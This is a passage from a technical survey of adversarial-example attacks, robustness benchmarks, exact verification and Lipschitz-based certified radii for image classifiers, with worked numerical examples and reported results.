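The second term is the amount by which the output for class $t$ falls below the highest output, and it is zero once class $t$ matches the highest output. Running the attack for every wrong class and taking the size of the smallest perturbation found gives an estimate of the boundary distance.

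The constant $c$ sets how much the gap counts relative to the perturbation's size. In the linear example, a perturbation of length $s$ straight towards the boundary leaves a gap of $2 - 5s$, so the objective is $s^2 + c(2 - 5s)$ up to the boundary and $s^2$ beyond it. If $c = 0.1$, the minimum is at $s = 0.25$, where the classifier still outputs class 1. For $c \ge 0.16$, the minimum is on the boundary, at $s = 0.4$.

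For a deep network nobody knows this threshold in advance, so the attack has to search for the smallest $c$ that works. A larger $c$ would do no harm if the optimiser always found the true minimum, but in practice it makes gradient descent close the gap quickly without doing enough to keep the perturbation small. When Carlini and Wagner compared possible penalties, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ for each image, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round.

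That comparison also shows why attacks mostly use the logit gap and not the probability gap. On MNIST, with a randomly chosen target class, the logit version found an adversarial example every time and the probability version only 44% of the time. The softmax is almost flat near the original image, so $c$ has to be enormous for the search to move at all, and that value is far too large once the search nears the boundary. For one penalty built on the softmax, the average gradient was about half a million times larger at the adversarial example than at the original image.

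The attack keeps colour values valid by writing each one as $\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising $w_i$ without restriction. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is hard to minimise by gradient descent because its gradient affects only the coordinate with the largest change. If two coordinates are nearly tied, gradient descent reduces one while the other grows, then does the reverse. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% after each success.

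The attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool but was typically 10 to 100 times slower than its predecessors. Its average $\ell_2$ perturbation was 0.17 on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, and 0.32 on an ImageNet network, compared with 0.91.

### Pulling the search back towards the input

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, the attack that Ngnawé and colleagues used to test margin consistency. FAB keeps DeepFool's linearisation but corrects its drift away from the original input. At each iteration, it projects both the current point and the original input onto the linearised boundary, then takes a weighted average of the two projections as the next point. The original input's weight grows with the current point's distance from the linearised boundary, up to a cap of 10% in the paper's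 MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments.

On the parabola, DeepFool and FAB take the same first step, ignoring a small overshoot that FAB also uses. At the second step, DeepFool moves to a point 0.539 from the input. FAB gives the original input's projection its maximum weight of 10% and reaches a point that is 0.528 from the input and closer to the curve than DeepFool's. Once the predicted class changes, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the input and continues from there, which brings it along the boundary towards the nearest point. At the end, a short search between the input and the best adversarial example removes any unnecessary distance.

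FAB also handles the limits on pixel values differently from DeepFool. Suppose both features of the linear example had to lie between 0 and 1. DeepFool's first step would take $b$ to $-0.32$, and resetting it to 0 would leave the point $(0.76, 0)$, with a score of 1.28. Each further step would reduce the remaining score by only 36%. FAB computes the nearest point of the line that respects the limits, $(1/3, 0)$, and moves directly to it. With these limits the distance is 0.67, so the valid range of the inputs is part of the definition of the distance.

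Croce and Hein compared attacks on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at five perturbation sizes each. In the $\ell_2$ norm, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 45.1% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 35.6% under FAB with 100 random restarts. Attacks can only overestimate robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is the closest to the true value. FAB needs three passes per iteration and, in its basic form, a gradient for every class. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, Croce and Hein recommend a version that targets one likely class at a time.

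### A limit that moves

Another approach keeps an explicit limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of the perturbation and adjusts it during the search. FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), from Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, does this in every iteration:

1. If no adversarial example has turned up yet, set $\varepsilon$ to the current perturbation's size plus the first-order estimate of the distance still to go. After the first success, multiply $\varepsilon$ by $1 - \gamma$ whenever the current point is adversarial and by $1 + \gamma$ whenever it isn't.
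2. Take a gradient step that reduces the logit gap.
3. If the perturbation is now larger than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to fit, and reset any invalid pixel values.

The factor $\gamma$ starts at 0.05 or 0.3 and falls to 0.0001 by the end of the run. In the linear example, the first limit is already correct, at $2/5 = 0.4$. Suppose that later in the search the limit is 0.42 and $\gamma$ is 0.05. The score at the edge of the permitted region is $-0.1$, so the attack succeeds and the limit drops to 0.399. The score there is 0.005, so the attack narrowly fails and the limit rises again. As $\gamma$ shrinks, these swings around 0.4 get smaller. On a curved boundary, the point also slides along the boundary, because each gradient step moves it toward the lowest logit gap that the limit allows.

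FMN needs no constant $c$ and no complicated projection. On three robust CIFAR-10 networks, it came within 10% of its final $\ell_2$ distance in at most 28 queries. It builds directly on DDN (Decoupled Direction and Norm), which always rescales the perturbation to exactly the current limit. This rescaling works well for $\ell_2$ but poorly for sparse perturbations.

### Sparse changes and general solvers

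Counting the changed coordinates, as the $\ell_0$ norm does, gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth surrogate,

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001.$$

Each term is zero for an unchanged coordinate and close to 1 for a clearly changed one. The sum is 1.97 for the perturbation $(-0.24, -0.32)$ and 0.996 for $(0, -0.5)$, which also reaches the boundary of the linear example. The attack lowers the surrogate count throughout, and also lowers the logit gap as long as the answer is still correct.

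On its own, this would leave many tiny nonzero changes. The attack therefore removes every change below a threshold, which it raises after a success and lowers after a failure. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the attack needed to change a median of 11 of an image's 3,072 colour values, compared with 26 for FMN. The closest competitor, an attack by Brendel and Bethge that starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original, needed 16 and took six times as long.

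All these methods rely on hand-designed rules for step sizes, penalties or projections. PWCF (PyGRANSO With Constraint-Folding) instead uses a general solver for constrained optimisation. "Folding" merges the thousands of limits on individual pixels into a single constraint so that the solver can handle the problem. PWCF works with almost any distance that has a usable gradient, including measures of perceptual similarity. The solver also checks whether its answer satisfies the conditions for a local minimum, but this check can't rule out a closer adversarial example elsewhere.

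### Attacks of a fixed size

The most widely used attacks don't look for the smallest perturbation at all. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a size $\varepsilon$ as given and tries to make the loss $\mathcal{L}$ as large as possible within it:

$$x_{k+1} = P\big(x_k + \eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_k)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $P$ moves the point back to the nearest permitted one. For $\ell_\infty$, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

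In the linear example with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, PGD moves to the far edge of the permitted region, where the score is $-0.5$. This shows that the boundary distance is at most 0.5, but PGD does not try to minimize the size of the perturbation, so it misses the closer adversarial examples at 0.41. With a limit of 0.3, it finds no adversarial example. Estimating the distance with PGD therefore requires repeating the attack with different limits.

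AutoAttack also tests robustness at a fixed perturbation size, although one of its four attacks, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines FAB with two versions of APGD and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and halves them at set checkpoints if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

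AutoAttack records whether any of its four attacks succeeds at a chosen perturbation size. Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten sizes per model to approximate a robustness curve, which a minimum-norm attack provides in one run. But if a threat has a known limit, a fixed-size attack directly tests robustness at that limit and can stop at the first success.

The two kinds of search can be combined. Scionis and colleagues turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack by giving each image its own perturbation limit, which shrinks when the attack succeeds and grows when it fails, much as in FMN.

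### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Papers that introduce a new attack nearly always report that it outperforms earlier ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues argue in *AttackBench* (AAAI 2025) that such comparisons are often unfair because they use different models, different code and different amounts of computation. Two attacks run for the same number of iterations can still differ in computation, because an iteration may take two passes through the network in one attack and many more in another.

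AttackBench wraps each model in code that counts forward and backward passes and stops the attack after 2,000. It then takes the smallest successful perturbation found during the run, whereas many implementations return only the last one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation size, it searches over $\varepsilon$ within the same limit. According to the project page, the benchmark covers 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the inventors' own code, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. The page reports 815 comparisons in total, although the runs that the paper lists by norm and dataset add up to 650.

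Since nobody knows the true distances, the benchmark measures each attack against the whole pool. For every image it takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found, and treats these as the results of one ideal attack. Let $\rho$ be the model's accuracy on unaltered images and $\varepsilon_0$ the size at which the ideal attack has changed every correct answer. Let $A$ and $A_*$ be the areas under the robustness curves of the tested attack and the ideal attack, up to $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality score is

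$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_*}.$$

A score of 1 means the attack matched the pool's best result on every image, and a score of 0 means it never succeeded below $\varepsilon_0$. The global score is the average of these scores over models.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly, and the pool's smallest distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. An attack finds 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The curve is cut off at 0.6, so the 0.8 counts as 0.6, and the attack's area is 0.433, against 0.4 for the ideal attack. Its score is $(0.6 - 0.433)/(0.6 - 0.4) \approx 0.83$. If we add a fourth image, on which the attack and the pool both find a distance of 6, the score rises to 0.98 with the same errors on the other three. Cinà, Rony and colleagues intend the penalty to be milder on very robust models, but this also means that a high score doesn't guarantee accurate distances on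 most images.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Runner-up | Best on ImageNet | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero, 99.8% | FMN, 87.5% |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD, 98.0% | PDPGD, 97.3% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | DDN, 98.6% | Targeted APGD, 98.1% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5% | Targeted APGD, 99.2% | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2% |

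A few attacks take all the top places. PDPGD (Primal-Dual Proximal Gradient Descent) adjusts the weight of the misclassification penalty during the search, and targeted APGD tries several wrong classes in turn. APGD does well even though it was designed for a fixed perturbation size. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks set their step length independently of the gradient's magnitude, and none uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that others found. Three of the benchmark's authors also helped develop σ-zero, but its lead in $\ell_0$ is too wide to depend on fine details of the scoring.

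Two implementations of DeepFool had $\ell_2$ scores of only 41% and 32% on CIFAR-10. DeepFool stops at the first success and used only a fraction of the permitted passes. The 2,000-pass limit also disadvantages attacks designed for long runs. Carlini and Wagner's method normally takes up to 10,000 steps for each value of $c$, but the benchmark limited its entire search to 2,000 passes. The ranking therefore shows which attacks do best with default settings and a moderate number of passes, and a slow attack could find smaller perturbations with more passes.

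Implementations of the same attack differed as much as different attacks did. On CIFAR-10 in the $\ell_1$ norm, APGD scored 90.9% with the original code and 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The toolbox's version restarts five times by default, which used up its passes before it could try smaller perturbation limits. On ImageNet in the $\ell_2$ norm, the original code scored 36.2% and another library's version 95.9%. Cinà, Rony and colleagues point to the loss function. The original used cross-entropy, while the library divides the logit gap by another difference between logits, so that the scale of the logits cancels out.

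The team reports five programming errors in the attack code and describes three. The original code of Brendel and Bethge's attack crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. One library's DeepFool fails on images with a certain label, and another library's $\ell_0$ version of FMN crashes when shrinking a perturbation.

### How the search affects a published distance

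A weak search makes a model look robust. Pintor and colleagues' measurements on two MNIST networks show how much the measured distance can depend on the search. The first network was adversarially trained against $\ell_2$ attacks, and the second was trained for provable robustness in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance that each attack found with about 1,000 queries per run, using the best of several runs for each image.

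| Attack | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| FAB | 2.62 | 2.97 |
| Brendel and Bethge | 2.61 | 1.61 |
| FMN | 2.50 | 0.94 |
| DDN | 2.56 | 0.79 |

The four attacks give results within 5% of each other on the first network, but on the second the largest result is nearly four times the smallest. Someone who used only FAB would conclude that the second network is more robust, when its median distance is less than a third of DDN's figure for the first. Comparing two models with the same attack is unfair if the attack works well on one and badly on the other. Pintor and colleagues suspect that noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs hamper the search on such networks. Results also depend on the attack's settings, and FAB's median on the second network rose from 2.97 to 16.3 with a single configuration for all images.

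The same problem has inflated published robust accuracies. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. In an extreme example from their work on FAB, a CIFAR-10 network had 90.2% robust accuracy under PGD but 0.3% under FAB, both at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 8/255. The network's logits were so large that rounding made the gradient of the cross-entropy loss vanish. Dividing the logits by a million, which doesn't change the network's predictions, lowered its robust accuracy under PGD to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it further to 2.5%.

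A published distance therefore means little without the name of the attack, the implementation, its settings and the number of queries. Running several different attacks and keeping the smallest result for each image can only improve the estimate. Cinà and colleagues also test for broken attacks by running them with no limit on the perturbation's size. An attack should then succeed on every image, because it could replace the image entirely. One library's version of Brendel and Bethge's attack succeeded on only 38% of CIFAR-10 images in this test. Passing the test rules out gross failures, but measuring how far a successful attack's result is from the minimum requires an exact solver, which works only on small networks.

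## Exact boundary distances and deterministic certified radii

To find the exact boundary distance of a ReLU network, a solver has to account for every possible combination of on and off units. A unit is on when the weighted sum it receives is positive. Once we fix which units are on, the distance formula for linear classifiers applies. But ten units can have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units can have more than $10^{90}$.

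Most of these combinations never occur near a given input. Within a small neighbourhood, many units stay on or stay off under every perturbation, and only the others, called unstable units, increase the number of cases to check. The number of unstable units grows with the size of the neighbourhood, so it is usually easier to prove that a classifier tolerates small perturbations than large ones.

### What NP-hardness implies

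The underlying yes-or-no question is whether some perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ changes the network's answer. Brau and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the proof that this question is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A "yes" is easy to check, because one forward pass confirms that a proposed perturbation works. A method that answered the question quickly for every network would also quickly solve thousands of scheduling and logic problems that have no known fast method. Computing the distance is not much harder, because setting $\varepsilon$ to the midpoint of the range in which the distance can lie and answering the question halves that range.

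Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe test problems that illustrate the connection to logic. Each problem starts from a list of clauses such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The network takes one input between 0 and 1 per variable. A hidden unit can check a clause by computing $\max(1 - s, 0)$, where $s$ is the number of true terms, so it outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1. The network can then reach a chosen output only if the clauses have a solution.

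NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical inputs may still be easy. Four tools in the competition solved all 100 of these logic problems, which had up to 100 variables, within time limits that averaged about 100 seconds per problem. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. Another set of problems in the competition came from ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network to have more unstable units but the same outputs. The boundary distance doesn't change, but proofs about it take longer.

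Defending a classifier is probably harder than attacking it. *Asymmetries in Adversarial Settings* (Marro, 2022) proves that attacking a classifier is NP-complete, while finding parameters that make it robust is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Problems in the class $\Sigma_2^P$ involve deciding whether some choice exists that no countermove can defeat, and most theorists believe its complete problems are harder than any in NP.

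### Encoding the network for a solver

A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU network this way, we give each unstable unit a switch $z$ that is either 0 or 1. If the unit's sum $u$ lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $m$, four constraints describe its output $h$:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge u, \qquad h \le m z, \qquad h \le u - l(1 - z).$$

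The second and fourth constraints force $h = u$ when $z = 1$, and the first and third force $h = 0$ when $z = 0$. The solver then minimises the size of the perturbation, subject to another class scoring at least as high as the original one. All the constraints are linear in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the $\ell_2$ norm adds a quadratic constraint.

The solver first lets each switch take any value from 0 to 1. This makes the problem easy, but the distance it finds is too small, so it serves as a lower bound. The solver then fixes switches one at a time, which raises the lower bound. The size of any perturbation it finds that changes the predicted class is an upper bound. When the two bounds meet, the distance is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the true distance still lies between them.

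### Interval bounds, linear bounds and branching

Faster verifiers don't look for the smallest perturbation. They fix $\varepsilon$ and try to prove that the difference between two logits stays positive. A network with two hidden units shows where such proofs lose precision. Let $p$ and $q$ be the changes to two input features, and let the logits of the two classes differ by

$$g(p, q) = 2 - \max(p + q, 0) - \max(p - q, 0).$$

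The gap is 2 with no perturbation. Suppose each feature can change by at most $\varepsilon$. Each unit can reach $2\varepsilon$, but they cannot both do so at once, because the first needs $q = \varepsilon$ and the second needs $q = -\varepsilon$. Their outputs sum to at most $2\varepsilon$, so the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance to the boundary is 1.

Interval bound propagation computes a range for each unit separately and passes only these ranges to the next layer. Here the ranges allow both units to reach $2\varepsilon$ at once, which gives the bound $g \ge 2 - 4\varepsilon$ and proves robustness only for $\varepsilon < 0.5$. The bound is loose because the ranges don't record that both units depend on the same $q$. In a deep network, such losses accumulate from layer to layer.

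Linear bound propagation keeps each bound as a linear function of the input. Between $u = -2\varepsilon$ and $u = 2\varepsilon$, a unit's output lies on or below the line $(u + 2\varepsilon)/2$. The mixed-integer constraints give the same upper limit when the switch can take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the lines for the two units cancels $q$ and leaves $p + 2\varepsilon$, which is at most $3\varepsilon$. This proves robustness for $\varepsilon < 0.67$.

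Branch and bound closes the remaining gap by treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$ the linear bound on $g$ is $2 - 2.4 = -0.4$, which proves nothing. If the first unit is off, only the second contributes, by at most 1.6, so $g \ge 0.4$ and this case needs no further splitting. If the first unit is on, the linear bound is still $-0.4$, so we split on the second unit too. With both on, the outputs add up to $2p \le 1.6$. With only the first on, they add up to $p + q \le 1.6$. In both cases $g \ge 0.4$, so the proof needs three cases instead of four. The saving can be much larger on a large network, because a good bound on one case settles all the on/off combinations within it at once.

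α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, combines linear bounds with branching and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor. It also tunes the slopes of its bounding lines by gradient ascent, and it can use a mixed-integer solver on smaller networks. Vibecheck came second. Its developers created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

### Model sizes and time limits in 2026

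Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools on problems ranging from image classification to power grids. A tool solved a problem if it proved a stated property or found a counterexample within a time limit.

| Network | Parameters | Limit per problem | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 100% of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 80% of 200 |
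| Tiny-ImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 89% of 200 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 100% of 18 |

Verifiers succeeded on the collision-avoidance networks even though each network's 300 hidden units give about $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive units. These networks have only five inputs, however. A deliberately simple entry that used linear bounds without branching proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold for them, while five tools with more elaborate methods proved all 139.

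Some of the 18 VGG-16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel, so that result is less impressive than the network's size suggests. The figures for the two sets of residual networks understate what verifiers can do on typical images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these problems, had removed the images that simple bounds could handle.

Some images remain hard to verify even for networks trained to be easy to certify. The competition included problems from six such networks for CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Before the competition, their proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 reached the limit without an answer, after over 800 hours of computation in total.

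These unanswered cases can make it impossible to rank two classifiers. At an $\ell_\infty$ size of 2/255, one CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 66.0%, which is the share of images that it classified correctly and the verifier proved robust. A wider version had 60.3%. But the verifier timed out on 6.6% of images for the first network and 14.3% for the second, so true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% for the first and 74.6% for the second, and the wider network may be more robust.

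A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN, gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample; α,β-CROWN gave one. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems on two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. But ACT received ten penalties on other problems, and the transformer problems are a weak check on false proofs because their designers had removed the images on which an attack succeeded. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to supply a separate proof that others can check.

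### How close attacks come to the exact distance

Marro used a mixed-integer solver to measure the error of attacks directly. The dataset from this work, UG100, covers six small architectures, three for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10. Marro trained each architecture normally, adversarially and with a method that makes ReLU networks easier to verify. The resulting 18 networks have between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters.

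The solver searched for the exact $\ell_\infty$ distance for about 2,250 images from each dataset, with up to two hours for the main run. It proved its answer optimal in about 96% of the MNIST cases and 98% of the CIFAR-10 cases, and Marro left out the rest. The work took about 45,000 core-hours, roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network.

Marro had first run seven attacks on each image, including DeepFool, Carlini and Wagner's attack, PGD and simple random noise, and kept the smallest perturbation. These distances also gave the solver an upper bound to start from, which saves time. They were on average 4.1% larger than the exact values on MNIST and 2.2% larger on CIFAR-10. Running the attacks for longer hardly helped, since a faster version, which ran most of them for only 200 steps, gave distances 4.7% and 2.0% too large and took about eight hours on a desktop computer. Combining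 attacks did help, since the single attacks that best predicted the exact distance had larger errors, 11% for PGD on MNIST and 6% for DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

The attacks were less accurate on adversarially trained networks. With the longer runs, the average error rose from 3.1% for ordinary training to 5.2% on MNIST, and from 1.7% to 3.6% on CIFAR-10. The largest average error was 8.8%, for one adversarially trained MNIST network. Even for that network, the estimated distances were close to a linear function of the exact ones ($R^2 = 0.98$), so the attacks ranked the images by distance almost correctly. This supports using attack distances in tests of margin consistency, which compare the order of those distances with the order of the logit gaps.

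These results also help explain why the upper bounds from attacks in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds from certificates. If attacks were about as accurate on those networks as on Marro's, most of the gap came from loose certificates.

But Marro's networks are far from typical, with only one or two hidden layers, and the CIFAR-10 ones classify only 32% to 56% of images correctly. Marro also spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand. On one of the MNIST networks that Pintor and colleagues tested, the median distances from four attacks differed almost fourfold, so at least one attack gave distances that were far too large.

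### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant gives a certificate without any search. Suppose that the vector of logits moves by at most $L$ in Euclidean length per unit of $\ell_2$ change in the input, so that a perturbation $\delta$ shifts the logits by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$. By the inequality that Kalita and Singh proved, closing a logit gap $\gamma$ takes a shift of length at least $\gamma/\sqrt{2}$. To change the answer, a perturbation therefore needs $L\|\delta\|_2 \ge \gamma/\sqrt{2}$, and so

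$$d_2(x) \ge \frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Brau and colleagues give versions for other norms. The factor $\sqrt{2}$ becomes 2 if $L$ is defined with the $\ell_\infty$ norm on both inputs and logits, and 1 if it is defined with the $\ell_1$ norm on both.

The certified radius depends on how the classifier's logits are written. The shared example specifies only the difference between them, $g = 3a + 4b - 1$. If the first logit is $g$ and the second is always zero, then $L = 5$ and the certified radius at $(1, 0)$ is $2/(5\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.28$. Adding $10a$ to both logits doesn't change any predictions, but it raises $L$ to 16.7 and reduces the radius to 0.08. If the logits are $g/2$ and $-g/2$, then $L = 5/\sqrt{2}$ and the radius is 0.4, which equals the exact distance to the boundary.

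Bounding the difference between the logits directly avoids this problem. The difference has a Lipschitz constant of 5 however we write the logits, so the radius is always the exact 0.4. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) states the two-class certificate in this form, as the absolute value of the score divided by the score's Lipschitz constant. With more classes, each difference $z_i - z_j$ has its own constant $L_{ij}$, and the certified radius is the smallest value of $(z_i - z_j)/L_{ij}$ over the rival classes $j$.

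A good value of $L$ is hard to find for a deep network. Computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) note in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*. The standard shortcut is to multiply the constants of the layers. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and a ReLU's constant is 1.

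The product is usually far too large, because it is exact only when each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, together they change nothing. The true constant is then 1, but the product is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Ten such pairs give a bound of about a million. More careful methods account for how the layers interact. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports reducing the bound on CIFAR-10 from 35.45 to 13.58, which would multiply every certified radius by 2.6 if the logit gaps stayed the same.

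Even the best global constant can give a certified radius well below the true boundary distance, because it reflects the steepest point anywhere in the input space. In the curved example from the DeepFool discussion, $g = 3a + 4b - 1 + 5b^2$, the boundary is 0.50 from $(1, 0)$. If $b$ can range from $-1$ to 1, the gradient can be as long as 14.3, and the certified radius is only 0.14. Considering only the gradients inside the certified ball raises the radius to 0.27.

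### Networks built for a small constant

Many researchers now design networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too. Orthogonal weight matrices work well for this because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. For the linear layers, the product of the individual constants is therefore exactly the Lipschitz constant of their composition.

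Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train with orthogonal weight matrices. The oldest adds a penalty to the training loss, $\|W^\top W - I\|^2$, which is zero only if $W$ is orthogonal. This pushes $W$ close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. A stricter method computes $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal, such as the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$. In two dimensions, this gives a rotation, with the angle as the trainable parameter. The disadvantage is that every training step has to evaluate the formula. In the third method, the optimiser moves $W$ only within the set of orthogonal matrices.

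A small Lipschitz constant $L$ still gives only a small certified radius if the logit gaps are also small. A network with $L = 1$ needs a gap of $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$ to certify a radius of $\varepsilon$, so training usually penalises smaller gaps, for example with the loss $\max(\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon - M(x), 0)$, where $M$ is the true-class gap.

Ideally, the score equals the distance to the boundary. Dividing the shared example's score by 5 achieves this, since $(3a + 4b - 1)/5$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere and equals 0.4 at $(1, 0)$. Some researchers train networks to have this property near the boundary, so the certificate there equals the exact distance.

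Hu and colleagues applied the third training approach to networks with up to two billion parameters. Image networks usually combine neighbouring pixels using convolutions. Their design, LipNeXt, also replaces these with shifts that move some of the features by one position. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves lengths. The table compares LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues. Certified accuracy is for $\ell_2$ perturbations.

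| Network | Parameters | Extra training images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

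At a similar size, the new design improves certified accuracy by 0.6 points at the smaller radius and 3.4 points at the larger one. Adding images from a generative model helps both designs considerably more than the change in design does. On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of images correctly and certifies 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, compared with 49.3% and 37.6% for BRONet without extra images. At a radius of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network.

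These radii are small. An $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 levels out of 255, or each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two thirds of a level. Still, Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing currently achieve the best certified robustness in the $\ell_2$ norm, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). The certificates from randomized smoothing are statistical.

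Transformers don't fit this scheme easily. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another, so the output can change arbitrarily fast and the layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Modified attention layers have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A Lipschitz constant for only part of a network can also be useful. Khan and colleagues prove that if the last layer's prediction stays the same within a distance $r$ in feature space, and the earlier layers have a Lipschitz constant $L$ near the input, then the whole network's prediction stays the same within a distance $r/L$ of the input. The exact distance in feature space is easy to compute for a linear last layer, so only the earlier layers need a bound. In their experiments, they encourage a small $L$ by adding random noise to training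 images and penalising large changes in the features. This doesn't rule out larger changes between the sampled points, so they describe their networks' robustness as empirical, not certified.

### Estimates that carry no guarantee

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) relies on samples in a similar way, although people often list it among the certification methods. It estimates the largest local gradient in four steps:

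1. Draw random points from a ball around the input and divide them into batches.
2. At each point, compute the length of the gradient of the difference between two logits, and keep the largest value in each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes maxima that have an upper limit, and take its limit as the Lipschitz constant.
4. Divide the logit gap by this constant.

If the constant were correct, the score would be a lower bound on the boundary distance, provided that it did not exceed the radius of the ball. But a ReLU network's gradient jumps from one linear region to the next, and random points can miss a small, steep region. The estimated constant is then too small, so the CLEVER score is too large and may exceed the true distance, in which case a perturbation smaller than the score can change the classification.

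Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, used CLEVER to estimate a lower bound on the distance. For the upper bound, they ran two attacks on each image and kept the smaller perturbation. They found the attacks effective but CLEVER disappointing, and they trust only the upper bound. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, also call CLEVER slow and often incorrect, though they were proposing a competing measure. A reliable lower bound has to come from a verifier or a proven Lipschitz constant.

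Another approach is to approximate the distance and bound the error. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, compute the gradient once, follow it in a straight line and measure the distance at which the score reaches zero. They prove that the error of this estimate is bounded for inputs within some distance $\sigma$ of the boundary. The size of $\sigma$ depends on the first and second derivatives of the score, which determine how sharply the boundary curves.

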